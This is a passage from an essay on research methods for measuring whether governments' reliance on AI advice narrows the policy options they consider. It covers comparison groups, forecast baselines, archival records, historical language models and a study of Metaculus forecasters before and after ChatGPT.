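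Rubinstein and colleagues propose estimating a range for a policy's effect in each state instead of relying on averages. In their simulations, these ranges showed more reliably than group averages whether a policy had raised or lowered the outcome in a particular state. The same method could work for cities. Suppose a city that uses AI loses three options while comparable cities without it lose one. If earlier records show that the city's count sometimes drifted from theirs by as much as one option, AI removed between one and three options.

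Their approach assumes that one state's policy does not affect another's, but cities copy each other. For example, Kingsland's data center ordinance began as another county's proposal. A city that never used AI could copy an ordinance that a model had drafted elsewhere, and that city's policy would then be poor evidence of what cities do without AI.

Comparing cities also misses constraints that apply to the whole country. If the national government drops a levy on AI companies for fear of losing access to their systems, no city has the levy, however little AI it uses. The same is true of options that a country loses through competition with other countries. A study of cities is therefore best suited to detecting the effects of similar advice.

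Comparing ministries has similar limits. Most governments have only a few dozen, and they do very different work. They also depend on each other. If the finance ministry uses a model to screen every spending proposal, that model can still affect a ministry that forbids AI.

Researchers could also compare policy areas. Suppose a housing ministry lets officials use AI for rent policy but not for building safety. Over five years, the number of options for which it estimates costs falls from eight to five for rents and from six to five for safety. The rent count fell by two more than the safety count, so AI appears to have removed two options from rent policy. But if using AI on rents gave officials more time to develop safety options, the safety count is higher than it would have been without AI, and the comparison exaggerates the loss.

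Even if every government relied fully on AI, comparing policy areas could reveal whether governments were avoiding some options for fear of losing access to it. If they were, options would disappear mainly in areas that providers care about, such as data protection and competition law, rather than in areas such as school meals or bus routes. A general wish to attract technology investment could produce the same pattern, so it would help to check whether the options returned in countries that had made it easier to switch providers.

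### From a relative effect to a total effect

All these comparisons measure relative effects. To find the total effect of AI, researchers need to know or assume what would happen with no exposure to AI.

A few units with very low exposure can be almost as useful as unexposed ones. De Chaisemartin and colleagues call them "quasi-stayers". One of their examples is a 2001 trade reform that removed the risk of a sudden increase in American tariffs on Chinese goods. The possible increase ranged from 2 to 64 percentage points across 103 industries, so the reform hardly affected those at the bottom of the range.

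The method needs a lot of data because it estimates what would have happened without exposure using only the units with almost none. In a simulation where exposure was spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true effect was 1.67, the typical error was about 1.2 with 100 units and 0.5 with 500. With about 190 countries, the error would still be large, but there might be enough municipalities if some used almost no AI.

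If no unit has close to zero exposure, researchers can assume how losses vary with exposure. The estimate of 3 for countries A and B assumed a straight line from full exposure down to none. With at least three levels of exposure, researchers can check whether the losses lie on a straight line, but only across the levels they observe. Suppose that any use of AI removes one option, greater reliance removes up to three more, and other causes remove none. A would lose 4 options and B would lose 3.4, as before, and the losses of countries with exposures in between would fall on the same line. The estimate would still be 3, although full reliance had removed 4.

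A study of Russian television shows how much the assumed shape can matter. In 1996 a new channel, NTV, became the only one the government did not control. By the 1999 election, the share of people who could receive it ranged from 28 to 91 percent across 1,938 subregions. The original study assumed a straight line and estimated that going from no access to full access raised the vote for Yabloko, an opposition party, by 1.8 percentage points. De Chaisemartin and colleagues let the effect per unit of exposure vary with exposure and estimated an increase of 12.8 points. The same method implied that full access reduced turnout by 28 points, which they consider implausibly large.

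Researchers can also calculate bounds, the highest and lowest effects that fit the data, without choosing a shape. The original estimate for another opposition party, SPS, was a gain of 6.7 points. De Chaisemartin and colleagues assumed only that the effect of full access was no larger than 13 points in either direction, and found that the average effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 10.

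The bounds are this wide because even the least exposed subregion had 28 percent coverage. In simple cases, the share of the assumed range that the data cannot rule out equals the lowest exposure divided by the average. With exposures of 0.8 and 1.0, that share is 0.8 divided by 0.9, or 89 percent, so researchers would learn very little beyond their assumptions. If the lowest exposure were 0.1 and the average 0.5, only 20 percent would remain.

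Assumptions about the sign of an effect can narrow the range further. If AI added no options in either country, other causes removed at most the 3.4 options that B lost. Under ordinary parallel trends, those causes removed the same number in A, so AI removed at least 0.6 of the four options that A lost. If other causes added no options either, AI removed at most four. The total effect on A is therefore between 0.6 and 4 options, without any assumption about the shape of the response or whether A and B respond alike.

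If the two countries respond alike, and each increase in reliance removes no more options than the one before, the lower bound rises to three. But AI may well add options in a small ministry that lacks expertise, and then even the bound of 0.6 could be wrong.

The effect of competition between countries depends on how much AI the rest of the world uses, so researchers would also need to try calculating it with an explicit model. In the earlier example, a government could afford to have human officials decide every permit only if other countries did the same. Researchers could use a model to estimate the cost of each of the twelve options that A's ministry once costed, with and without rivals using AI. They could then count the options that become too expensive only because rivals use it. If there were two, and comparing countries showed that A's own reliance on AI had removed one more, A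 would have lost three options in total.

That total would depend on uncertain forecasts of investment and on a limit the government may never have stated. If the government would accept a larger loss, the human-only rule might remain possible despite competition. Researchers could partly test the model by checking whether the ministry stopped estimating the costs of the two options the model identifies.

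## Forecasting what would have happened without AI

Comparing heavier and lighter users of AI gives a total effect only if researchers assume something about what happens at zero exposure. But every ministry that relies on AI today once had zero exposure. A forecast-based counterfactual uses those earlier years instead of a comparison group.

Researchers fit a pattern, such as an average or a straight line, to each ministry's count of costed options in the years before it adopted AI. They extend that pattern to a later year to project how many options the ministry would have costed without AI, then subtract the projection from the observed count. They average these differences over all ministries so that errors specific to one ministry tend to cancel out.

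Difference-in-differences uses unexposed countries to estimate L(t), the change that affects every country in year t. Forecasting instead predicts L(t) from earlier years, so it still works when every country adopts AI at once. But if something unexpected happens to all countries after adoption, we would mistake its effects for effects of AI.

An older, related method, interrupted time series analysis, usually fits one model to the years before and after a change and assumes in advance what form the effect takes, such as a single permanent drop. *Causal inference and policy evaluation without a control group* (Cerqua, Letta and Menchetti, 2024) says the method usually needs a long record and gives one average effect for the whole period after the change. If a ministry lost no options in its first year with AI, then one, two and three in the following years, the analysis might give an average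 loss of 1.5, which would hide that the loss was growing.

### A trend or a flat baseline

Suppose a ministry costed an average of 13, 12.5 and 12 options per policy area in the three years before it adopted AI, and 9 three years after. The size of the loss depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Projection without AI | Options lost to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three earlier years | 12.5 | 3.5 |
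| Last year before AI | 12 | 3 |
| Straight line through the three years | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The three counts cannot show which baseline is right. If the count was falling because public debt was rising, and debt kept rising, the straight line is reasonable. If the count was falling from a pandemic peak, it might have settled at 11 without AI, which would make the loss 2. There may also have been no trend, since a count that moves up or down at random each year has a one-in-four chance of falling twice in a row.

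A trend also makes the projection more sensitive to mistakes. With three years of data, the straight-line projection for three years after the last count is

−(5/3) × 13 + (1/3) × 12.5 + (7/3) × 12 = 10.5.

The last count has a weight of 7/3, so any error in it more than doubles in the projection. If officials had recorded 11.5 instead of 12, the projection would be 9.3 and nearly all of the loss would disappear. A curve that passed exactly through the three counts would do even worse. It would project 5.5 options, so AI would seem to have added 3.5.

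### Simple forecasts from short histories

The economists Irene Botosaru, Raffaella Giacomini and Martin Weidner developed a method for histories this short, which Celli and colleagues also test. It fits a separate flat line, straight line or simple curve to each unit's history, extends it forward, and averages the gaps between actual and projected outcomes.

Forecasts of what would have happened without AI need to be unbiased more than they need to be accurate for each ministry. Suppose one method misses each ministry's count of policy options by two, too high or too low at random, while another misses by only half an option but is always too high. Over 100 ministries, the first method's errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.2 in the average. The second method's average is 0.5 too high, and adding more ministries would not reduce that error.

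Botosaru and colleagues prove that if outcomes fluctuate around a fixed level or wander without a trend, any weighted average of past values is an unbiased forecast as long as the weights add up to one. The weights in the straight-line formula add up to one, so fitting an unnecessary trend adds noise but no bias. Leaving out a real trend causes bias. In one of their simulations, outcomes rose by one a year and the policy had no effect, but using the average of the previous five years as the baseline gave an estimated effect of 3. They recommend reporting results for several baselines, from a flat line to a cubic curve.

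Cerqua and colleagues instead test how well several machine learning algorithms predict earlier outcomes, then forecast with the most accurate one. This approach can use much more information about each unit, but the most accurate algorithm may not be the least biased. *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (2025) checked predictions of this kind, made partly from other units' records, against six experiments with real control groups. Its two-step method correctly detected the effects and their direction, but machine learning could bias estimates of their size, particularly when researchers used historical data to evaluate a long-term effect.

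Botosaru and colleagues also repeated two studies of American state laws without comparison groups. One concerned no-fault divorce laws and suicide among women in 36 states, and the other medical cannabis laws and opioid deaths in 34. Like methods that use comparison groups, theirs found no statistically significant effect in either case. This agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that their method works, because an imprecise method can easily fail to find an effect.

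The states also passed these laws at different times, the divorce laws between 1969 and 1985 and the cannabis laws between 1999 and 2017. A single recession would have come before the law in some states and after it in others, so it would have distorted the average less than if every state had acted at once.

Their third example shows how forecasts can overstate an effect when the timing is the same everywhere. In the summer of 2015, large numbers of refugees reached some Greek islands and far fewer reached others nearby. Forecasts suggested that the far-right party Golden Dawn then gained between 2.7 and 5.4 percentage points in the municipalities with many arrivals, depending on the baseline, but also 0.6 to 3.2 points in the other municipalities. Subtracting the second gain from the first gave about 2 points with every baseline, close to the original study's estimate. Without the other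 municipalities for comparison, a researcher could have estimated an effect more than twice as large. If all governments come to rely on AI at about the same time, there will be no comparison group.

### When a policy reaches everyone

Forecasting can still be useful when every unit is affected. Cerqua and colleagues used it to study how the COVID-19 pandemic, which hit every region of Italy, affected schooling there. They found that students' performance fell across the country, especially in areas that already had higher unemployment, more inequality and lower educational attainment.

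Celli and colleagues show that forecasts can also measure the total effect of a policy that spills over from one unit to another. In the earlier example, a country lost one option to its own reliance on AI and two to competition, and comparing countries revealed only the first loss. A correct forecast would reveal all three losses, because neither effect existed in the years before AI. It could not separate the two effects, however, because those years include no case of a country without AI whose rivals used it.

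This result requires three assumptions. Units must not have reacted to the policy before it began. Whatever drove their outcomes before the policy must continue to affect them in the same way. Past outcomes must contain enough information to predict later ones.

Celli and colleagues tested the method on a map of 3,109 US counties. In each simulation, 200 counties adopted an imaginary policy whose effects reached every other county but weakened with distance. The true average effect was 1.26. Over 200 simulations, the average estimate from each of two forecasting methods was within 0.06 of that figure, but the estimate from a single simulation was typically off by about 0.6.

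With so many counties, errors specific to each county nearly average out. Most of the remaining error must come from random yearly shocks that the simulation applied to all counties alike. These shocks cancel out over 200 simulated histories, but researchers studying AI will have only one real history. In another version of the simulation, some counties were unaffected and researchers knew which ones, so they could use difference-in-differences. This reduced the typical error to about 0.02.

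The method can also change the conclusion of a real study. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish center in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government stationed police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. An earlier study compared city blocks and found that car theft fell by about 75 percent on protected blocks but did not change appreciably one or two blocks away. Celli and colleagues used the blocks' earlier records to forecast thefts on all 876 of them.

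| Blocks | Number of blocks | Change in thefts per block, August | Change in thefts per block, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37 | −0.049 | −0.046 |
| One block away | 161 | −0.035 | −0.032 |
| Two blocks away | 226 | +0.064 | +0.054 |
| Farther away | 452 | +0.041 | +0.030 |
| All | 876 | +0.029 | +0.022 |

By this estimate, thefts fell near the police but rose by about 25 overall in August. Celli and colleagues think the police pushed thieves toward other blocks. Using the farthest blocks as the baseline would have hidden the rise there.

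But a citywide rise in car theft unrelated to the police would have produced much the same pattern. The records began only in April, so the forecasts could not account for any usual August rise in thefts. Celli and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable because they looked only two months ahead, but they warn that such assumptions are hard to sustain for long-term effects.

### Why AI is a harder case

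A government's reliance on AI has no single starting date, unlike the arrival of the police in Buenos Aires, which happened within weeks. Officials may have used chatbots privately in 2023, two years before their ministry bought a license, and a minister may have dropped a levy on AI companies even earlier. The models also keep changing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the length of tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024.

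Researchers can end the baseline before AI could plausibly have influenced policy, but then they have to forecast further ahead. If they end it in 2021 instead of 2024, a projection for 2028 has to cover seven years instead of four. The last two years of the baseline would also be pandemic years, when governments considered measures they would normally have ruled out.

Frank and colleagues show that it can be misleading to date AI's effects from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used American unemployment insurance records through October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to be claiming benefits. In the occupations most exposed to AI, this risk started to rise in early 2022, months before the release, and leveled off afterward. Interest rates had begun to rise eight months before the release. Exposure to AI appeared to have a large effect after November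 2022 when the researchers left interest rates out of their model, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

Interest rates and AI use rose during some of the same years, so no statistical model can separate their effects perfectly. The records also don't cover the more capable models of 2026. But ChatGPT cannot have caused a rise that began before its release, and a before-and-after study that started in November 2022 could easily have attributed the rise to ChatGPT.

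A study of policy options would face the same problem. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised energy prices and added to inflation. This may have led ministries to estimate the cost of price caps and subsidies they would otherwise have ignored, while higher interest rates made other programs unaffordable. Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, and new governments often drop their predecessors' proposals. A forecast based on earlier years would have missed most of this, and it is hard to say whether these omissions would make AI look more or less harmful.

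### Slow narrowing

Forecasts also get less accurate further into the future. The table below shows the typical error in a straight-line projection for one ministry if each of its yearly counts is typically off by half an option.

| Years after the baseline ends | Error with 3 years of data | Error with 10 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 options | 0.3 options |
| 3 | 1.4 options | 0.4 options |
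| 10 | 3.9 options | 0.8 options |

Averaging over many ministries would shrink these errors, but it would not shrink an error common to all the forecasts, such as assuming that a worldwide decline would continue when it was about to stop.

Waiting for a slow effect to grow may not help either, because the uncertainty in the projection can grow just as fast. Suppose ministries were losing policy options before AI, but researchers know only that the rate was between 0.1 and 0.3 a year. If the true rate was 0.2 and AI adds 0.1, ministries lose three options in ten years. The projected loss without AI is one to three, so the evidence is consistent with AI having no effect. After twenty years, ministries have lost six options and the projection is two to six, so the evidence is still consistent with no effect. A sudden loss of two options in the first year would be much easier to detect, because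 the projected loss for that year is at most 0.3.

Some events have no comparison group but are still easy to study because they are short and happen repeatedly. Shu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Treatment Effects Analysis with Always-Missing Controls*, estimated what Walmart would have sold without Thanksgiving or Christmas, using sales from before and after each holiday over several years. In a test on six departments, their method's error for Thanksgiving was 4 to 10 percent, compared with 9 to 253 percent for a forecast from earlier sales alone. Unless governments stop relying on AI, researchers studying its effect on policy will have only data from before it was adopted to forecast from.

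### Checks that help

Researchers can measure how well their forecasts work by pretending that AI arrived earlier than it did. For example, they could use data through 2016 to project the number of options in 2019, when AI advice cannot have been responsible for any difference. If the projections were typically wrong by two options, an apparent loss of 1.5 options would be very weak evidence that AI had reduced the number. Celli and colleagues ran a similar test on the weeks before the Buenos Aires attack and found mostly small errors. But a test on calm years understates the error to expect in years with a war or a financial crisis.

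An outcome that AI should not affect can help with those years. Botosaru and colleagues suggest estimating the shocks from an outcome that responds to them as the outcome of interest does, but does not respond to the policy being studied. Suppose a government bans AI from its work on military bases. Its defense ministry was on course to estimate the costs of six options for the bases but does so for only five, while its housing ministry was on course for 10.5 options and completes 9. If budget cuts explain the defense ministry's loss and also removed one housing option, AI removed only the other half an option from housing policy.

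That check again relies on a comparison group, so it has some of the problems described earlier. The defense ministry may be better protected from budget cuts than the housing ministry, and the finance ministry's use of AI could still affect defense. It might be better to use several outcomes that AI would affect differently, if it affected them at all. If they all fell short of their forecasts by about the same amount, a shared shock would be a more likely explanation than AI.

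Researchers can also include measured causes, such as debt and interest rates, in the forecast. This would have prevented much of the error that Frank and colleagues describe. But it removes part of AI's effect if AI changes those causes. For example, if competition over AI reduces a country's tax revenue and raises its debt, a forecast that takes the higher debt as given would miss some of the options the country lost because of AI.

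A loss of variety would be fairly strong evidence that AI had narrowed policy choice if it appeared suddenly, exceeded the forecast errors for earlier years, and remained whether the baseline was flat or sloping. The evidence would be stronger if outcomes that AI should not affect stayed close to their forecasts. Researchers would need counts from well before 2022 to look for such a loss, and would mostly have to reconstruct them from archives.

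## Using records made before AI

Archives can supply data for forecasts and also show which policies ministries considered before officials had access to chatbots. Scientists have recovered baselines from old material in at least two cases where a pollutant had reached nearly everyone they could test.

### Lead and fluorochemicals

American companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s. Robert Kehoe, a pathologist whose research the industry funded, studied workers at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made the additive. He compared those who handled it with those who did not. Both groups had lead in their blood, so he concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the comparison group was also contaminated, he tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. But the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead (Needleman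 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*). Kehoe's view prevailed until the late 1960s.

The geochemist Clair Patterson discovered the error while trying to measure the age of the Earth. His laboratory chemicals contained much more lead than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, then tested material that had escaped modern pollution, including mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from deep in the Pacific and dated layers of Greenland ice. He found that people now had about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as their distant ancestors did. Patterson proposed calling current levels "typical" and using "natural" only for levels before human contamination.

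He had reached a similar figure before he had any ancient tissue to test. According to Caltech's *Lead*, from October 1965, he estimated natural levels from the amounts of related metals, such as calcium and barium, in people and their surroundings. He and his colleagues also used isotopes to trace the source of the lead. Lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote mountain had the same mix of isotopes, while prehistoric lead from the ocean floor had a different one. Later work on skeletons supported his estimate. According to *Historical overview and new directions in bioarchaeological trace element analysis*, the ratio of lead to calcium in ancient Peruvians was a hundredth of that in modern English and American people.

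Something similar happened at the manufacturer 3M in 1997. A laboratory working for the company had used Red Cross blood as a clean comparison for factory workers' blood, but kept finding PFOS in the Red Cross samples. PFOS is an industrial chemical related to ingredients in 3M's stain repellents. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) describes how Kris Hansen, a 3M chemist, then tested blood from hundreds of people at more than a dozen blood banks and found PFOS in every sample. Her managers suspected that her equipment was contaminated, and without a clean sample she could not easily prove them wrong.

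Hansen found PFOS in Michigan blood from around 1970 and Swedish blood from 1957. She found none in some samples from rural China, where few people used the products, or in blood that predated the chemical, which CBS News says came from Korean War recruits. She recalled that the doubters were quiet at that point.

The age of the oldest samples strongly affected how much of the rise in perfluorooctanesulfonate (PFOS) a study could detect. Olsen, Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked at 3M, report in *Historical Comparison of Perfluorooctanesulfonate, Perfluorooctanoate, and Other Fluorochemicals in Human Blood* (2005) that tests detected no PFOS in blood from 100 Korean War-era recruits, pooled into ten samples. In and around one Maryland county, the median was 29.5 nanograms per milliliter in 1974 and 34.7 in 1989, and the average in 2001 was 35. A study that started in 1974 would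 have missed most of the rise, and one that started in 1989 would have found almost no change.

A study of policy options could go wrong as Kehoe's did if its comparison group were a ministry that bans chatbots but reads consultants' reports written with them. Records from before 2022 are safer, but they provide a less certain baseline than PFOS researchers had. PFOS has no natural source, so those researchers knew that blood would contain none without industry. The number of options ministries considered varied from year to year long before AI, so an old record shows only how many they considered then, and researchers still have to project what the number would be now without AI.

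### Shifting baselines

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses against that level. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. Suppose a ministry estimates the cost of 12 policy options in 2020, 10 in 2030, 8 in 2040 and 6 in 2050. An official who joined in 2040 would notice a loss of two options by 2050, although the ministry had lost six since 2020.

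In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive their environment. Of the 64 measures with a clear direction, 55 showed older people holding higher baselines. In one Italian study, the youngest generation of fishers named over 80 percent fewer depleted species than the oldest. They counted the direction of each result, however small the difference. About 80 percent of the measures concerned people such as fishers and farmers, and few concerned policymakers.

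Interviews with retired officials are not enough to recover an earlier baseline, because older people can remember the past as better than it was. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, describe research by Mastroianni and Gilbert, who found that people consistently think others have become less kind and honest. Yet surveys taken over the years show that people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed fairly stable. A retired official who remembers bolder debates may be right, but only documents from the time can settle the question. Interviews can still help identify which documents to look for.

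### What government records can show

No single kind of document records every option a government considered.

| Record | Options it shows | Options it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Option papers | Those that officials put to a minister | Those that officials dropped before writing the paper |
| Costing requests | Those that someone wanted to price | Those that officials priced informally |
| Consultation drafts | Those that the government was willing to publish | Those that it ruled out earlier |
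| Rejected bills | Those that had at least one sponsor | Those that nobody thought worth introducing |

Costing requests come closest to measuring the width of policy choice. In the Netherlands, the CPB, a government research institute, has costed parties' election programs since 1986 and publishes the results. But the number of parties taking part has changed, so a raw count of proposals would be misleading. Option papers contain more of what officials privately considered, but they are harder to get. British government files normally become public after about 20 years, so researchers without special access may have to wait until the early 2040s to read papers from 2022.

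Changes in record-keeping can look like narrowing. Suppose a ministry considers ten options for lowering rents in both 2015 and 2030. In 2015, officials argue by memo, and memos on eight options survive. In 2030, they reject five options while talking to a chatbot, then write papers on the other five. The archive shows a fall from eight options to five, although the ministry considered ten each time. The options missing from the 2030 papers would be in the chatbot sessions, if anyone kept them. Kingsland's city manager kept such sessions, but few of the other governments that received the same records request released theirs.

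Kehoe's work contains a real example of such a mistake. In 1966 he told a Senate committee that lead in Cincinnati's air had declined since the Second World War. Needleman notes that the early samples came disproportionately from industrial sites, which may alone explain the decline.

Researchers can partly correct for missing documents by comparing two sets of records. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose the surviving option papers from 2015 mention eight options and the surviving costing requests mention six, with four in both. The requests include half of the options in the papers, so they probably include about half of all the options considered, which makes the total about 12. If the papers from 2030 mention only four options and the requests mention six, with two in both, the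 requests again include half, and the estimate is still 12. The number of options considered has probably not changed, even though the papers mention half as many.

The calculation assumes that options found in one set of records are no more likely than other options to appear in the second. Important options probably appear in more records of every kind, so the estimate will tend to be too low. Comparisons between years can still be sound if this bias stays about the same.

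Researchers could also distort the evidence from old records while studying them, much as Kehoe's laboratory contaminated his samples. Reading thousands of files is slow, so they may ask a language model to list the options in each one. Suppose a ministry considered four familiar options and four unusual ones in 2015, but only four familiar ones in 2030. If the model overlooks unusual ideas, it would count four options in both years, and the researchers would miss the drop from eight to four. Having people read a random sample of the files would reveal the error.

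### Models trained on older text

Language models trained only on text from before a certain date may offer a quicker way to study past published discussion. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduces ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. A researcher could compare how the 2021 and 2024 versions of ChronoGPT complete a sentence about lowering rents. If the later version listed fewer options, published discussion might have narrowed, but this would not show that ministries considered fewer options.

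The larger models of this kind have much earlier cutoffs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on English text from before 1931. They also trained a second model with the same design on modern web text, so that differences between the two would come from the text and not from the model's size. But the older text was transcribed from scanned pages with many errors, so the two training sets differ in quality as well as period.

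Modern information can also leak in. An early version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt being president in 1936, and the current one has information about the United Nations. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge answers while training talkie to hold conversations, and the early version ended up "speaking in listicles". A model that had acquired that style from modern AI would be a poor baseline for studying lists of policy options.

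Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, avoided some of this by training their model to follow instructions with example answers that could use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus common function words such as "the". But books make up over 99 percent of the text they trained it on, and parliamentary debates only 0.36 percent. The model has therefore learned much more about what authors published than about what politicians discussed, and its training text probably includes very little of what officials rejected in private.

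*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best at recognizing likely answers but were much worse than commercial models at writing their own. No model was fully persuasive. Underwood and colleagues warn that compressing documents into a model may smooth out differences between the documents. If so, a historical model would list fewer options than ministries actually considered, and comparing its list with today's options would understate any narrowing.

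Asking a current model to pretend it is 2015 is no substitute, because the instruction doesn't reliably remove what the model learned about later years. Extra training on old text doesn't fully solve this problem either. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), a model trained this way produced writing that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

Yakura and colleagues, who ran an experiment with the historical model talkie, say that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the time believed. Historical models could still help show whether an idea was in circulation. If a model with a 2015 cutoff readily mentions a tax on empty homes, ministries that left out that option in 2015 probably could have found it. Historical models would also be useful in tests of monoculture, which need some models that differ from the rest.

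### The fingerprint test

Old records can also show which way policy has moved. A fingerprint test checks whether decisions have moved toward the models' known leanings, and whether they have moved most where people use AI most. Both should be true if AI advice shapes decisions.

Climate scientists use the same idea because they have no second Earth without greenhouse gas emissions to compare with ours. They use physical models to calculate the pattern of warming each possible cause would produce. A brighter sun would warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere above it, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. Measurements show the second pattern, which rules out the sun as the main cause.

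Applied to policy, the test compares options with one another, so it could work even if every country relied equally on AI. Suppose 100 housing ministries adopt the same model in the same year, and it often recommends cash allowances but seldom mentions rent caps.

| Option | Ministries costing it before | Ministries costing it after |
|---|---|---|
| Cash allowance | 30 | 45 |
| Public building program | 30 | 25 |
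| Rent cap | 30 | 15 |

A shared yearly term like L(t) can account for the fall in the total from 90 to 85, but not for why allowances gained and rent caps lost. A budget crisis would also be a poor explanation, because allowances cost the government more than rent caps do. With dozens of options, a close match between the model's leanings and the changes would be hard to explain by chance.

But other causes could produce the same match. Models learn from what people write, so their answers may reflect where opinion was already heading. If economists had turned against rent caps before 2022, models would have learned this from their articles, and ministries might have dropped them without asking a model. Climate scientists can calculate the effects of sunlight and carbon dioxide from well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of what ministries would do without AI.

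A match also wouldn't prove that policy choice had narrowed, because a ministry might add the options the model suggests most often while keeping all of its own. The test would miss options that governments dropped for fear of losing access to AI, unless the models also tended to omit them.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tried this kind of test on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

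Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like one, and notes that correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from other research, not from these 568 questions. Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts also makes their errors correlate. If half the answers were yes and two models gave unrelated random forecasts around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would still correlate at 0.86. The models' average correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that they reach their forecasts in the same way.

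Next, Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro took the crowd's last forecast before November 1 and its first after February 1, 2023, then fitted the equation:

change in crowd's forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast) + error

The coefficient β₁ measures how far the crowd moved toward the truth, as it should when news arrives, and β₂ measures any further movement toward the models. The crowd tended to move in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20, but β₂ was small and not statistically significant once the equation accounted for the truth.

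| Pull on the crowd's forecast | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (β₁) | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Models (β₂) | 0.023 | 0.025 |

Suppose the crowd had given an event a 40 percent chance, the models gave it 70 percent, and it happened. By these estimates, the truth pulled the crowd's forecast up by 3.7 points and the models pulled it up by 0.7. For each point of gap between the models' forecast and the crowd's, the 95 percent confidence interval for the models' pull runs from −0.027 to 0.073 points. The truth's estimated pull is about 0.062 points per point of gap, which is inside that interval, so the study can't rule out that the models had a stronger pull than the truth did.

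Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Spiro calculates that this study had 23 percent power to detect an effect as large as the one it estimated. Such a study would miss a real effect of that size about 77 percent of the time, and would find no significant effect about 95 percent of the time if there were none. Because these chances are similar, someone who had considered the two possibilities equally likely should still give the effect about a 45 percent chance after learning that the result was not significant.

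The study is better evidence against a large effect. It had 80 percent power to detect a pull of 0.063, so the same person should lower their estimate of the chance of an effect that large from 50 to about 17 percent. Detecting the smaller effect with 80 percent power would take about 1,300 questions, more than the 500 or so that Spiro suggests, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. With 500 questions, the power would be about 46 percent.

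Even the evidence against a large effect depends on whether the models Spiro tested lean the same way as those the forecasters could have used. Spiro questioned the models in 2025, but forecasters in early 2023 could have consulted only older ones. The "after" forecast could come as little as two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people relied on it. Spiro also had no record of which forecasters used AI, so he could not check whether heavy users' forecasts moved more. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and they had little reason to copy a model because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

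Finally, Spiro compared the pattern of errors across five topics. The biases in this table are in percentage points, and a positive bias means that forecasts of "yes" were too high on average.

| Topic | Human bias before ChatGPT | Human bias after | Models' bias | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +25.0 | −8.1 | +24.9 | 16 | 8 |
| Society | +13.3 | +2.7 | +16.7 | 31 | 15 |
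| Health | −1.6 | +16.8 | +12.1 | 34 | 6 |
| Economics | +0.1 | +1.7 | +7.9 | 20 | 11 |
| Geopolitics | +6.8 | −6.5 | +7.4 | 90 | 19 |

The correlation between people's pattern of biases and the models' fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT to −0.28 afterward. It should have risen if people had absorbed the models' biases. Spiro suggests that the models had learned biases people already had, and that forecasters may since have learned to correct for AI's overconfidence, especially about technology.

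The samples are too small to support much of this. By Spiro's own test, a change this large could easily be due to chance. The change also depends heavily on technology, a topic with only eight questions in the later period. Without that topic, the correlation falls only from 0.55 to 0.41. The earlier resemblance may also be partly an artifact. Spiro compares both periods with a single set of model biases, and if that set covers all the questions, about three quarters of those questions come from the earlier period. If few of the predicted events in a topic happened, the models and the crowd would both seem too optimistic about it, even if neither had influenced the other.

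The study does show that researchers cannot treat resemblance to AI answers as a sign of AI influence, since the human pattern already resembled the models' pattern before most people could use them. A study of ministries would need to measure how decisions changed, starting from records made before AI. It would also need the answers models were giving when officials made the later decisions. Providers regularly retire old models, so researchers would have to put the same policy questions to each new model when it comes out and save the answers.

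## What interruptions of AI access reveal

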